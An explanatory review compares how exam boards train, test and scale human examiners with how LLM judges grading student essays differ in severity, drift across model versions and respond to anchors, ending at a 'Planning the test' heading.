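Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), which covers seven exam boards, and its *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describe the same main steps. Senior examiners first meet to mark a selection of real scripts, agree on a mark for each, and revise the mark scheme (the board's rubric) if students' answers show it needs changing. Some of the agreed scripts are used for practice, some for a qualifying test, and others for hidden checks during marking.

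The other examiners read the mark scheme, look through students' work and mark the practice scripts. Ofqual's *Online standardisation of assessors* (2020) recommends showing them the agreed mark and the reasons for it as soon as they submit each mark. They should read the reasons even if their own mark was right, because an examiner can reach the right total by crediting the wrong points. A team leader also gives each examiner personal feedback, ideally within 24 hours. Examiners need more practice scripts for long and varied answers than for short ones.

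To qualify, an examiner marks a fresh set of scripts with agreed marks, usually five to ten. Many boards allow a tolerance of up to 6% of the total marks, though it can be zero in subjects such as mathematics. On a 50-mark essay paper, an examiner could be 3 marks from the agreed mark and still pass. An examiner who misses the standard may get a second set, and one who fails again doesn't mark that paper.

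When examiners mark on screen, about one script in 20 is a seed, which looks like any other script but already has an agreed mark. According to Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), the examiner marks it without knowing that it is a seed or seeing the agreed mark. If the two marks are far apart, the board may stop the examiner from marking, retrain them, and check and correct their earlier marking. For scripts on paper, a team leader re-marks samples instead.

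Boards can also correct an examiner's marks, which Ofqual calls scaling. If an examiner is within tolerance but consistently 2 marks too generous, the board takes 2 marks off every script that person marked. Scaling works only if the examiner's severity stays the same throughout, so boards usually give no feedback on the first sample of paper marking. An examiner who learned of the problem would probably become stricter partway through. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) adds that a board may scale only part of the mark range, which helps if an examiner is harsh on strong scripts but fair to weak ones.

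A US testing program described in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) trains its raters in much the same way. They study a rubric and anchors for each score, practice with feedback, and then take a qualifying test on answers worth 0, 1 or 2 points. To pass, they must give the agreed score to at least seven of the ten answers in one of two sets. A rater who gives a 0 to an answer worth 2, or a 2 to an answer worth 0, fails that set.

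### What training and experience change

Training seems to make raters more consistent without making them equally severe. In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, Cushing Weigle (1998) had 16 raters score essays from a university's English placement test before and after training. At first, the eight inexperienced raters tended to be harsher and less consistent than the eight experienced ones. Training narrowed this gap and made most raters more consistent, but significant differences in severity remained.

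Human raters may get much of their calibration from seeing example responses. Davis (2014) found that experienced teachers who had seen only some examples, with no training or rubric, were about as consistent, and about as similar to each other in severity, as raters of operational language tests. Training then increased their agreement with each other. People without teaching experience might need more than examples.

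New raters also became more accurate on average as they scored more essays, though some improved more than others, according to *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (Choi and Wolfe, 2020). An extra training session raised their accuracy by about 6% on the essays used to test them before they started scoring, but by less on the essays used to monitor them while they scored. Choi and Wolfe attribute the difference to the test, which kept inaccurate raters from scoring.

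In the US program, performance on the qualifying test predicted later accuracy, while a rater's education, current teaching and number of past scoring projects did not. The study used 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to answers with agreed scores. The raters' scores differed from the agreed scores by an average of 0.16 points on the 0-to-2 scale. Differences between raters explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between answers, some of which were much harder to score, explained 22%. The data exclude raters who failed the test, which may partly explain why the differences between raters were small. The study also left out full essays.

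Training can also spread the wrong standard. In *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems*, Baird, Meadows and colleagues (2017) compared the marks of 567 A-level examiners, working in 110 teams, with the principal examiner's marks on the same scripts. Of the variation in accuracy that the exam paper's rubric type didn't explain, 16% was between teams and only 6% was between examiners within a team. Baird and colleagues suggest that team leaders had created local scoring cultures that departed from the principal examiner's standard. Agreement within a team, like agreement between two model judges, is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

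### Whether severity lasts

Eckes cites studies in which trained raters still differed in severity, and one in which the differences lasted three years. But *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable from year to year. In *Marker effects and examination reliability* (Baird, Hayes and colleagues, 2013), examiners' severity correlated moderately across years in geography but not significantly in psychology.

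Markers' severity seems to drift little within one round of marking. Baird, Hayes and colleagues found no sign of drift over three years of exams. *Changes in the severity of marking* looked at English writing tests and found that, on the shorter task, experienced markers gave a quarter of a mark more by their fifth check and new markers gave half a mark more. Both groups started out too severe, so the drift brought them closer to the agreed marks.

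*An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* studied a clinical skills exam for US doctors, where scaling, a statistical adjustment, can correct for each rater's severity. An adjustment estimated at one time could become much less useful over several months, and in some cases could do more harm than good.

### A judge that starts afresh every time

A model judge usually goes through none of this preparation. An examiner marking a twentieth script can remember the agreed scripts, the team leader's comments and the previous nineteen answers. The model has no record of the answers it has already graded, so it can't learn from having graded them too harshly. Its standard for a 7 comes from its original training and the wording of the prompt. An evaluator can choose scored examples and add them to the prompt.

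Because a model judge has no memory, it doesn't tire, and correcting one grade can't make it more lenient on the next. Scaling should therefore work better for a model judge than for a person, as long as the model, the prompt and the kind of answer stay the same.

### An audit of twelve judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 model judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen with the methods exam boards use on human raters. The judges graded 2,377 student essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and a few judges graded some essays five times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The project, including extra experiments, took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

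The first set contained 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. The judges gave each essay five sub-scores of up to 200, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays were in English and came from four writing tasks in ASAP, a US collection in which two trained raters scored every essay.

The table compares eight of the judges with the human scores on the Brazilian essays. A negative difference means that the judge scored lower than the human raters.

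| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The judges' average scores spanned 219 points, while all 12 correlations fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and Nova Lite the lowest, but they were equally severe. An evaluator could not have used a judge's correlation to predict how many students it would fail.

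The human scores are an imperfect standard. They come from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has only one set of scores, and there is no information about who gave them. If those markers were generous, the model judges only look harsh by comparison. However, the 219-point spread between the model judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

On each task in the American essays, two trained raters' average scores differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and most severe model judges was 15% to 33%. Part of this difference arises because the extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than the scores of two people. Sunkavalli allowed for this by comparing standard deviations and still found that severity varied about 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the raters. The raters had also trained for the task,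 while the judges had only a written scoring guide, so we can't infer much from this comparison about how far untrained people would differ.

All 11 judges were harsher than the human raters on all four American tasks, by between 12% and 31% of the scale on average. The wording of the guide partly determined which judges were harshest. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese guide, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity (a rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). Rewording the English guide changed the order much more (0.56).

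Weighted kappa falls when one rater is harsher than another, so differences in severity might also mislead evaluators who use it to rank judges. Sunkavalli tested this by subtracting each judge's average severity and ranking the judges again. Sixteen pairs changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce. The test could therefore have missed any effect smaller than about 0.11, and many of the judges are closer together than that.

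### Weak essays and strong essays

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, March 2026) reported similar problems with six GPT and Llama models. The study used two of the same American tasks and a set of essays by university students learning English. Each row below shows results for the first American task, compared against the first human rater.

| Second rater | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
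|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.14 |

For the two human raters, kappa and the correlation are equal. For each model, kappa is about half the correlation or less, which would be expected if the model ranked essays moderately well but used the scale differently from the human raters. The newer models in each family weren't consistently closer to human scores. Mathew and colleagues used one main prompt and the models' default settings, so a different prompt might have brought the scores closer. However, adding two scored essays or the student's school year brought only modest and inconsistent gains.

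Mathew and colleagues also found that the models avoided extreme scores and tended to score weak essays higher, and strong essays lower, than people did. When they read the essays with the largest disagreements, they saw that the models gave credit to short, underdeveloped essays that addressed the question, and took marks off well-developed essays for minor spelling and grammar errors.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge. An essay with a top human score is more likely than most to have been scored too high, so a second score will tend to be lower, whether it comes from a person or a model. Sunkavalli checked for this by sorting the American essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. On the two tasks that Mathew and colleagues had used, all 11 judges still compressed the scale. But there was no compression on a third task,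 and the pattern reversed on a fourth, which asked for long stories.

This check can't be done on the Brazilian essays because they have no second human score. The judges averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of those essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth, but they probably compress the range of scores less than these gaps suggest. Where judges do compress the range, adding the same number of points to every essay will still leave strong writers' scores too low and weak writers' scores too high.

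### Where the differences between scores come from

The audit had every judge score every Brazilian essay three times, so Sunkavalli could divide the variance in the scores by source.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 1.0% |
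| Judges' disagreements about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs of the same judge | 7.8% |

The first two rows add up to about 60%, which is the reliability of one score from a judge picked at random. Averaging an unlimited number of runs from that judge would remove only the last row and raise reliability to 65%. Removing overall severity instead would raise it to 72%. These figures describe agreement between judges, so an error that all 12 make would count as a real difference between essays. They also depend on which essays are in the sample.

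Severity hardly mattered in Lin's study of Taiwanese exams, where the judges mostly had official answers. The Brazilian essays had only general criteria, so each judge had to decide how good an essay must be to earn a sub-score of 160 out of 200. Lin also used fewer kinds of model, which may explain some of the difference.

Nine of the 12 judges reached a self-consistency of 0.80 with a single grading run, and the other three needed two. To assess accuracy on the American essays, Sunkavalli compared the best judge's typical (root-mean-square) error with the typical difference between the two human raters. The judge's error was slightly smaller on one task, at 2.63 points against 2.74, and larger on the other three, including one where it was 3.54 points against 1.88.

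### Sub-scores that share one impression

A rater who likes an essay's argument may also give it high marks for grammar. Measurement researchers call this the halo effect, and it makes sub-scores less useful to a student who wants to know what to improve. Some correlation between sub-scores is legitimate, since good writers are often good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore measured the correlation that remained after allowing for essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each criterion.

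When Sunkavalli had model judges score essays from two American tasks on the same criteria as the human raters, the judges showed less halo than the raters. The planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with an average of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the raters, but in that comparison the judges had scored Brazilian essays on different criteria.

| American task | Judges (median) | Two human raters |
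|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human raters' figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analyzed people alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the model judges. Sunkavalli ran the second analysis only after seeing the results of the first, and considers the question unresolved.

There is better evidence on how to reduce halo in model judges. Scoring each of the five criteria in a separate call lowered median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheap judges, and halo fell for five of the six. This method takes five calls instead of one, and the reduction in halo doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate.

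### Correcting severity with anchors

The remedy for a judge's overall severity is the same as a board's scaling. An evaluator subtracts the judge's average difference from the human scores on a set of anchors:

corrected score = judge's score − average of (judge's score − human score) over the anchors

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below the human raters on average, so this correction would add about that much to each of its scores. Sunkavalli tested several corrections on Brazilian essays that weren't among the anchors and averaged the typical error over the judges. These tests weren't part of the original plan, so they are more exploratory than the severity results.

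| Correction | Anchors | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Straight-line conversion | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten anchors were enough to get most of the improvement. A straight-line conversion can also change the spread of the scores, but its advantage over the simple correction was too small to be sure of. Matching percentiles, which gives the judge's median essay the human median score and does the same at every other percentile, did worse because it fitted chance patterns in the anchors.

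An error of 160 points is still large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, judging by Sunkavalli's conversion of points into standard deviations. Giving every essay the average human score would therefore have produced an error of about 180, which is lower than the uncorrected judges' error and not much higher than the corrected judges'. Some of the 160 points must come from errors in the human scores, but the audit can't show how many.

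Correction can also change which judge looks best. Sonnet 4.6 had the largest error of the 12, at 243 points, and Llama 3.3 had a smaller one, at 183. Subtracting each judge's average severity from its error leaves about 153 points for Sonnet 4.6, now the smallest of the 12, and about 180 for Llama 3.3, now the largest:

remaining error = √(typical error² − average difference²)

A severe judge can fail students whom human raters would pass. Sunkavalli tested this with a pass mark of 600 and Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. Without correction, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's, and 1% did the opposite. Correcting with 100 anchors cut the false fails to 10% but raised the false passes to 16%, because the extra points also lifted weak essays above the pass mark. Wrong decisions fell from 57% to 26%, which is still far too many for an exam.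 Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

On one American essay task, model judges can be compared with a trained human rater, using a second human rater's scores as the standard. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the uncorrected model judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

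A board scales an examiner's marks only if the examiner is within tolerance, and 6% of 1,000 marks is 60 points. Seven of the 12 judges were further than that from the human scores on average, even before counting their disagreements about particular essays, so a board would not have scaled them. An examiner with that record would probably have failed the qualifying test.

The anchors need to match the judging task. Using one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Brazilian essays changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations. A correction worked out for one rubric, language or type of essay may therefore be wrong for another. The judges in the audit also gave only scores, and a judge that explains its reasoning first might need a different correction.

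### When the model behind the judge changes

Replacing a model with a newer version is in effect changing examiners. In all five pairs of older and newer models in the audit, average scores on the Brazilian essays shifted by more than chance could explain.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
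| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next could have reported a 133-point fall in scores even though its students wrote just as well as before. The school could not have detected the problem from the correlation with human scores, which rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53. The direction of the change also varied between updates, as Sonnet became more lenient with one and much harsher with the next.

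Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay about the same while severity shifted. Had the prediction held, evaluators who tracked only kappa would have missed the shift. A fall in kappa still doesn't show whether the new model is harsher or more lenient, or by how much.

All the judges ran on one company's platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a shift could come from the platform's software or from the model. The platform also withdrew Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account partway through the project, so only 11 judges graded the American essays. People who run an open model on their own machines can keep the same version indefinitely.

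Others can watch for changes much as a board does with seeds. They keep a fixed set of essays, have the new version grade them, and compare each score with the old version's score for the same essay. A paired t-test shows whether the average change is too large to be chance:

t = average change / (standard deviation of the changes / √number of essays)

With 20 essays, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, and it gave a false alarm about 5% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100 essays. If the changes had a standard deviation of 50 points, a 19-point shift would give a t of 1.7 with 20 essays, which could easily be chance. With 100 essays, t would be 3.8, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. An evaluator should therefore use enough essays to detect the smallest shift that would affect a decision.

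This check can be run on essays without human scores, but recalibrating the judge after a shift requires them. In Sunkavalli's simulation of the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, correcting each version with 100 human-scored anchors reduced the false decline from 133 points to almost nothing on average, though any single correction could still be off by up to about 13 points.

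## Giving the judge scored examples and a record of past cases

Scaling corrects a judge's scores after grading. An evaluator can also try to give the judge some of what examiners gain from training and experience. The simplest way is to put scored examples, called anchors, in the prompt. The judge can also write notes as it grades and read them before later cases. A different approach keeps the judge unchanged and fits a small statistical model that uses the judge's output to predict the score a person would give.

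### Anchors in the prompt

A prompt with anchors contains the question and rubric, a few earlier answers with their agreed scores, and then the new answer. For the question about the central dogma of molecular biology, the anchors might be answers that experts scored 3, 6 and 9 out of 10. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The anchors don't change the model, so every call has to include them, and long anchors make each call more expensive.

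*Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (Huynh, Guerin and Callwood, 2026) describes a model judge that scores interviews with applicants to healthcare courses. It grades each criterion in a separate call, with one low, one medium and one high anchor. Huynh and colleagues also tried it on two of the American essay tasks from Sunkavalli's audit, then removed the anchors or replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one. The table gives the weighted kappa with human scores, averaged over the criteria.

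| Prompt | Essays of about 250 words | Essays of about 650 words |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rubric and anchors | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Detailed rubric, no anchors | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Generic rubric and anchors | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Two human raters | 0.62 | 0.53 |

Removing the anchors lowered agreement slightly more than making the rubric vague did. But weighted kappa rises when a judge's severity moves closer to the human standard, so we can't tell from these figures whether the anchors also helped the judge tell good essays from bad ones.

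In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, anchors didn't improve the ranking of the physics essays, although they cut the error of the judges' combined mark to 3.2 out of 100. That is less than the 6.8 marks by which two human markers differed on average, but the judges achieved it by bunching their marks together. The standard deviation of their marks fell from 9.8 to 4.3, below the human markers' 6.1. A rough calculation from the human markers' spread and reliability suggests that giving every essay the average human mark would have produced an error of only about 2 marks.

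### How the choice of anchors affects scores

Huynh and colleagues measured the effect of one-sided anchors. In this test, Llama 3.1 405B rated answers to one interview question from 1 to 7, scoring all nine criteria in one call.

| Anchors | Weighted kappa | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.215 | 1.44 |
| Three high | 0.280 | 1.27 |
| Three medium | 0.299 | 1.17 |
| Three low | 0.329 | 1.18 |
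| One low, one medium, one high | 0.363 | 1.17 |
| Two low, one medium, one high | 0.329 | 1.16 |
| Four high | 0.212 | 1.45 |

The mixed set had the highest kappa, and four high anchors did no better than none. Without anchors, the judge scored too generously, which may be why low anchors helped more than high ones. High anchors might help more with a judge that scores too harshly. Some of the differences between sets are small enough to be due to chance.

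Huynh and colleagues found that with four or more anchors, the judge's scores moved strongly toward the score of the last anchor. They report the fall in kappa but not how large this shift was. Li, Dou and colleagues had found a similar shift toward the score of a single reference answer. An evaluator can check for the last anchor's effect by regrading a sample of answers with the anchors in a different order.

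Huynh and colleagues found that a fixed set of anchors worked better than anchors chosen to resemble the answer being graded. The fixed set gave a kappa of 0.363. When software retrieved the three most similar answers instead, kappa was only 0.292, because most answers in the collection had high scores and so did the anchors. Replacing just one of the fixed anchors with a similar answer at the same level gave 0.329.

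Even a mixed set can include a poor example. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) keeps two example articles for each quality level in each field and picks one of the two at random for each prompt. This prevents one poor example from affecting every run, but it adds variation between runs.

There is little evidence on whether anchors from one topic work on another. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a study in which judges decided whether documents were relevant to a search. That study recommended using many examples from the same search, but it tested only one small model. None of the studies described here tried essay anchors on a new topic. A school that sets new questions each year should have people score a few answers to each new question before relying on old anchors.

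### A test of anchors against other techniques

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (April 2026), Lail and Markham tested a form of anchoring they call calibration context. They used 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that pairs each question with one good answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and its judgment counted as correct only if the good answer scored higher than all three others.

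The anchor was an answer to a different question, along with a score that GPT-5.4 itself had given it. The table shows the percentage of questions the judge got right with one call per answer and with the average of eight calls.

| Anchor | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 81.5 |
| High (a good answer) | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| Low (a poor answer) | 73.8 | 81.7 |
| Both | 72.8 | 81.5 |
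| From another category of question | 72.4 | 81.7 |

Anchors added 0.7 to 2.1 points with one call and almost nothing with eight. The margin of error on each figure is about 2 points. Other techniques gave better value, as shown in the next table, which lists costs relative to one GPT-5.4 call per answer.

| Technique | Questions right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| One call, with a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
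| Extra calls only where a smaller model's scores varied | 74.9% | 1.6× |
| Eight calls to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| Eight calls | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| Eight calls, with a low anchor | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| Eight calls, with the criterion | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| Anchor, criterion and eight calls to both models | 82.6% | 6.8× |

The criterion described what mattered for that category of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. Much of the gain from eight calls probably came from breaking ties, which fell from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%.

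This test provides little evidence about anchors scored by humans. An anchor that GPT-5.4 scored itself can't reveal that GPT-5.4 scores too harshly. The result depends only on which of four answers scores highest, so an anchor that corrected all four scores by the same amount wouldn't change it. The answers were also short, and Lail and Markham don't know whether the findings extend to documents.

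### Why one prompt doesn't suit every judge

An evaluator can also describe the human standard without showing any scored work. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, a 2026 study, tested this on 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities. The judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each graded every essay under 27 prompts, which combined three options for each of three features:

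- **Criteria:** none, a summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric.
- **Calibration:** none, the usual distribution of grades (for example, that about 25% of essays get a First, the top grade), or the distribution with a warning that models bunch scores near the average.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, assess three aspects first, or choose a grade band and then a mark within it.

The table shows the combinations with the smallest and largest typical (root-mean-square) errors at each university, in marks out of 100. The last column is the error from giving every essay the average mark.

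| University | Best combination | Error | Worst combination | Error | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini, full rubric, distribution and warning, direct | 5.8 | Claude, no criteria, no calibration, direct | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| B | GPT, full rubric, no calibration, grade band first | 9.7 | Gemini, full rubric, distribution, direct | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| C | Gemini, no criteria, distribution and warning, direct | 6.4 | Claude, no criteria, no calibration, three aspects | 10.2 | 7.0 |

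The best prompt for Gemini included the full rubric at University A and no criteria at University C. The prompt features that mattered also differed by judge. The choice of criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's error between prompts, while the method explained 35% for GPT. For Claude, the method explained 32% and calibration 24%. These shares are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 57% runs from 29% to 78%.

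Corsi and colleagues argue that the best combinations must be detecting real differences in quality, because they produce smaller errors than giving every essay the average mark. Some of that advantage is luck, though, because the researchers used the same essays, about 50 per university, to pick the best of many combinations and to measure how well they did. They have kept another 611 essays for a later test. The worst results show more clearly that a poorly chosen prompt can produce larger errors than ignoring the essays.

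### Notes carried from case to case

Anchors stay the same throughout grading, but a judge can also build up a record as it works. In December 2025, Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, proposed a method called Learning While Evaluating. The judge keeps a set of general instructions, which start out as a short request to write criteria and steps suited to each case. It then works through the cases in order:

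1. It uses the general instructions to write a grading prompt for the current case.
2. It compares the two answers with that prompt and gives a verdict.
3. It reviews its own verdict, rates the reasoning from 1 to 5 and suggests tips for future prompts.
4. After every four cases, it rewrites the general instructions to include the tips.

One revision, for example, added an instruction to weigh how much each error mattered. If the instructions exceed 10,000 characters, the judge shortens them to about half their length.

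The judge learns only from its own judgments, without human scores or feedback on whether its verdicts were right. In Selective Learning While Evaluating, a version that needs less computation, the judge first compares every pair of answers in both orders with an ordinary prompt. If the two verdicts agree, it keeps the verdict and learns nothing from the case. If they conflict, the method treats this as a warning sign and puts the case through the four steps.

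Jwa and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4.1 on 1,247 cases from VL-RewardBench and 1,000 from Multimodal RewardBench. Each case has an image, a question and two written answers. The table shows the percentage of cases the judge got right in both orders.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 52.9 | 74.7 | 1.0× |
| New prompt for each case, no learning | 52.9 | 74.2 | 2.5× |
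| Learning from every case | 64.6 | 72.7 | 10.9× |
| Learning from inconsistent cases | 64.8 | 80.8 | 3.9× |

This measure favors the selective version, which regrades only the cases where an ordinary judge changes its verdict with the order. The ordinary judge can't be right in both orders on those cases, so regrading them can't lower the score. A fairer test is how often the judge was right about these cases in a single order, which rose from 50% to 76% on the first benchmark and from 45% to 67% on the second. On these cases, the selective version also beat new prompts without learning, so the accumulated instructions seem to have helped.

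However, the selective version misses mistakes that the judge makes in both orders. On VL-RewardBench, 340 of the 999 consistent verdicts were wrong, and the method accepted all 340.

A judge that learned from every case did slightly worse than one using the ordinary prompt on Multimodal RewardBench. Bad tips from earlier cases may have affected later ones, but Jwa and colleagues didn't isolate this effect. An evaluator could measure it by adding a false tip early and counting how many later verdicts change.

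They tested whether the order of the cases matters, using three random orders. With GPT-4.1, the selective version's results varied by about 1 percentage point, while the version that learned from every case ranged from 61.0% to 67.7% on VL-RewardBench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, even the selective version ranged from 73.6% to 79.5% on Multimodal RewardBench. These are averages over many cases, so individual verdicts may have changed more often.

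Any such effect would be unfair to students, because an essay's score could depend on which essays the judge had graded before it. A safer design would have the judge write its notes while practicing on anchors with agreed scores, then use the same notes for every student. This is closer to how exam boards train examiners. TextGrad, an older method that Jwa and colleagues included for comparison, similarly revised a prompt using 20 labeled cases for one benchmark and 40 for the other, then kept it fixed. It got 61.5% and 74.1% of cases right in both orders, which was better than the ordinary prompt on the first benchmark and about the same on the second.

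### A model fitted to human scores

Subtracting a judge's average error is the simplest way to fit its scores to human ones. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) use a more flexible model that also learns how individual raters score. They developed it for conversations in which a chatbot answers questions about Microsoft's cloud services.

A language model, GPT-3.5, first answers nine questions about each conversation. Eight cover specific qualities, such as conciseness and the use of citations, and one asks how satisfied the user would be overall, from 1 to 4. The system records the probability of every possible response instead of just the most likely one. These probabilities are the input to a small neural network, whose weights combine a shared part with a personal one:

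weights for a rater = shared weights + adjustments for that rater

The network predicts the probability that the rater would give each score, and the final prediction is the probability-weighted average of the scores. It can therefore learn, without any change to GPT-3.5, that one rater rarely gives a 4 or that another cares most about citations.

Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated by the person who had taken part.

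| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own weighted score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network using only the overall question | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine questions, same for every rater | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Network using all nine questions, with rater adjustments | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Always predicting the average rating from the training data gave an error of 0.82, which was lower than the error of GPT-3.5's own score. Both the extra questions and the rater adjustments reduced the error.

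The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported figures are hard to reconcile. Hashemi and colleagues say the full network explains about three-quarters of the variance in ratings. That would require a correlation of about 0.87, but the reported correlations are 0.35 on real conversations and 0.40 on artificial ones. The researchers may have calculated the two measures differently.

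The approach also needs many more human scores than using a few anchors does, and Hashemi and colleagues didn't test it on new subjects. In their pilot, adding examples to GPT-3.5's prompt made no significant difference. Imitating individual raters makes sense for predicting whether a particular user will be satisfied. An exam board would want to fit the network to its agreed standard instead, because it aims to remove differences between examiners.

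### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A judge can also leave the hardest cases to people. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, propose combining a rubric, a few graded examples as anchors, and the option to pass an answer to a human grader. They tested the last of these by having Qwen 2.5 72B grade short science answers ten times each and keeping a grade only if enough of the runs agreed. Their results don't show separately what the anchors add.

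| Grading scheme | Agreement rule | Answers the judge graded | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Loosest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | Strictest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Loosest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | Strictest | 54% | 64.1% |

Based on these figures, with two categories the judge would have been right on about 52% of the extra answers that the strictest rule passed to people. That is close to guessing, so the rule chose those answers well. With five categories, the judge would have been right on about 53% of the extra answers, compared with 64% of the answers it kept. People would have had to grade nearly half of all the answers, and more than a third of the judge's remaining grades would still have been wrong.

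Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) proposes comparing different students' answers instead. After the first round of grading, a model would check small random groups of scored answers and flag cases where similar reasoning earned different marks. The instructor would review these cases and make the final decision. This would give the system a kind of memory without making any grade depend on the order of marking.

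Sapkota and Murshed haven't tested this audit. Their experiment, on about 28 university mathematics exams, compared a strict prompt with one that allowed more partial credit. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the generous prompt cut the average error in total scores from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation with human scores fell from 0.58 to 0.34. An audit for inconsistent marks might catch some ranking errors, but it would miss a judge that was equally harsh on everyone. To detect that harshness, the instructor would still need some answers with agreed human scores.

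## Testing the judge against experts and reporting its scores

After choosing a scale, a rubric and any references or anchors, an evaluator still has to test how well the judge grades the answers at hand. Published results are a poor substitute for this test because a judge's accuracy varies with the task and even with who wrote the answers. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) had people rate 2,079 long answers. On one set of factual questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's was 0.72 for answers by Llama 3 8B but only 0.23 for answers by Solar 10.7B. Each figure comes from about 50 answers, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

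### Planning the test

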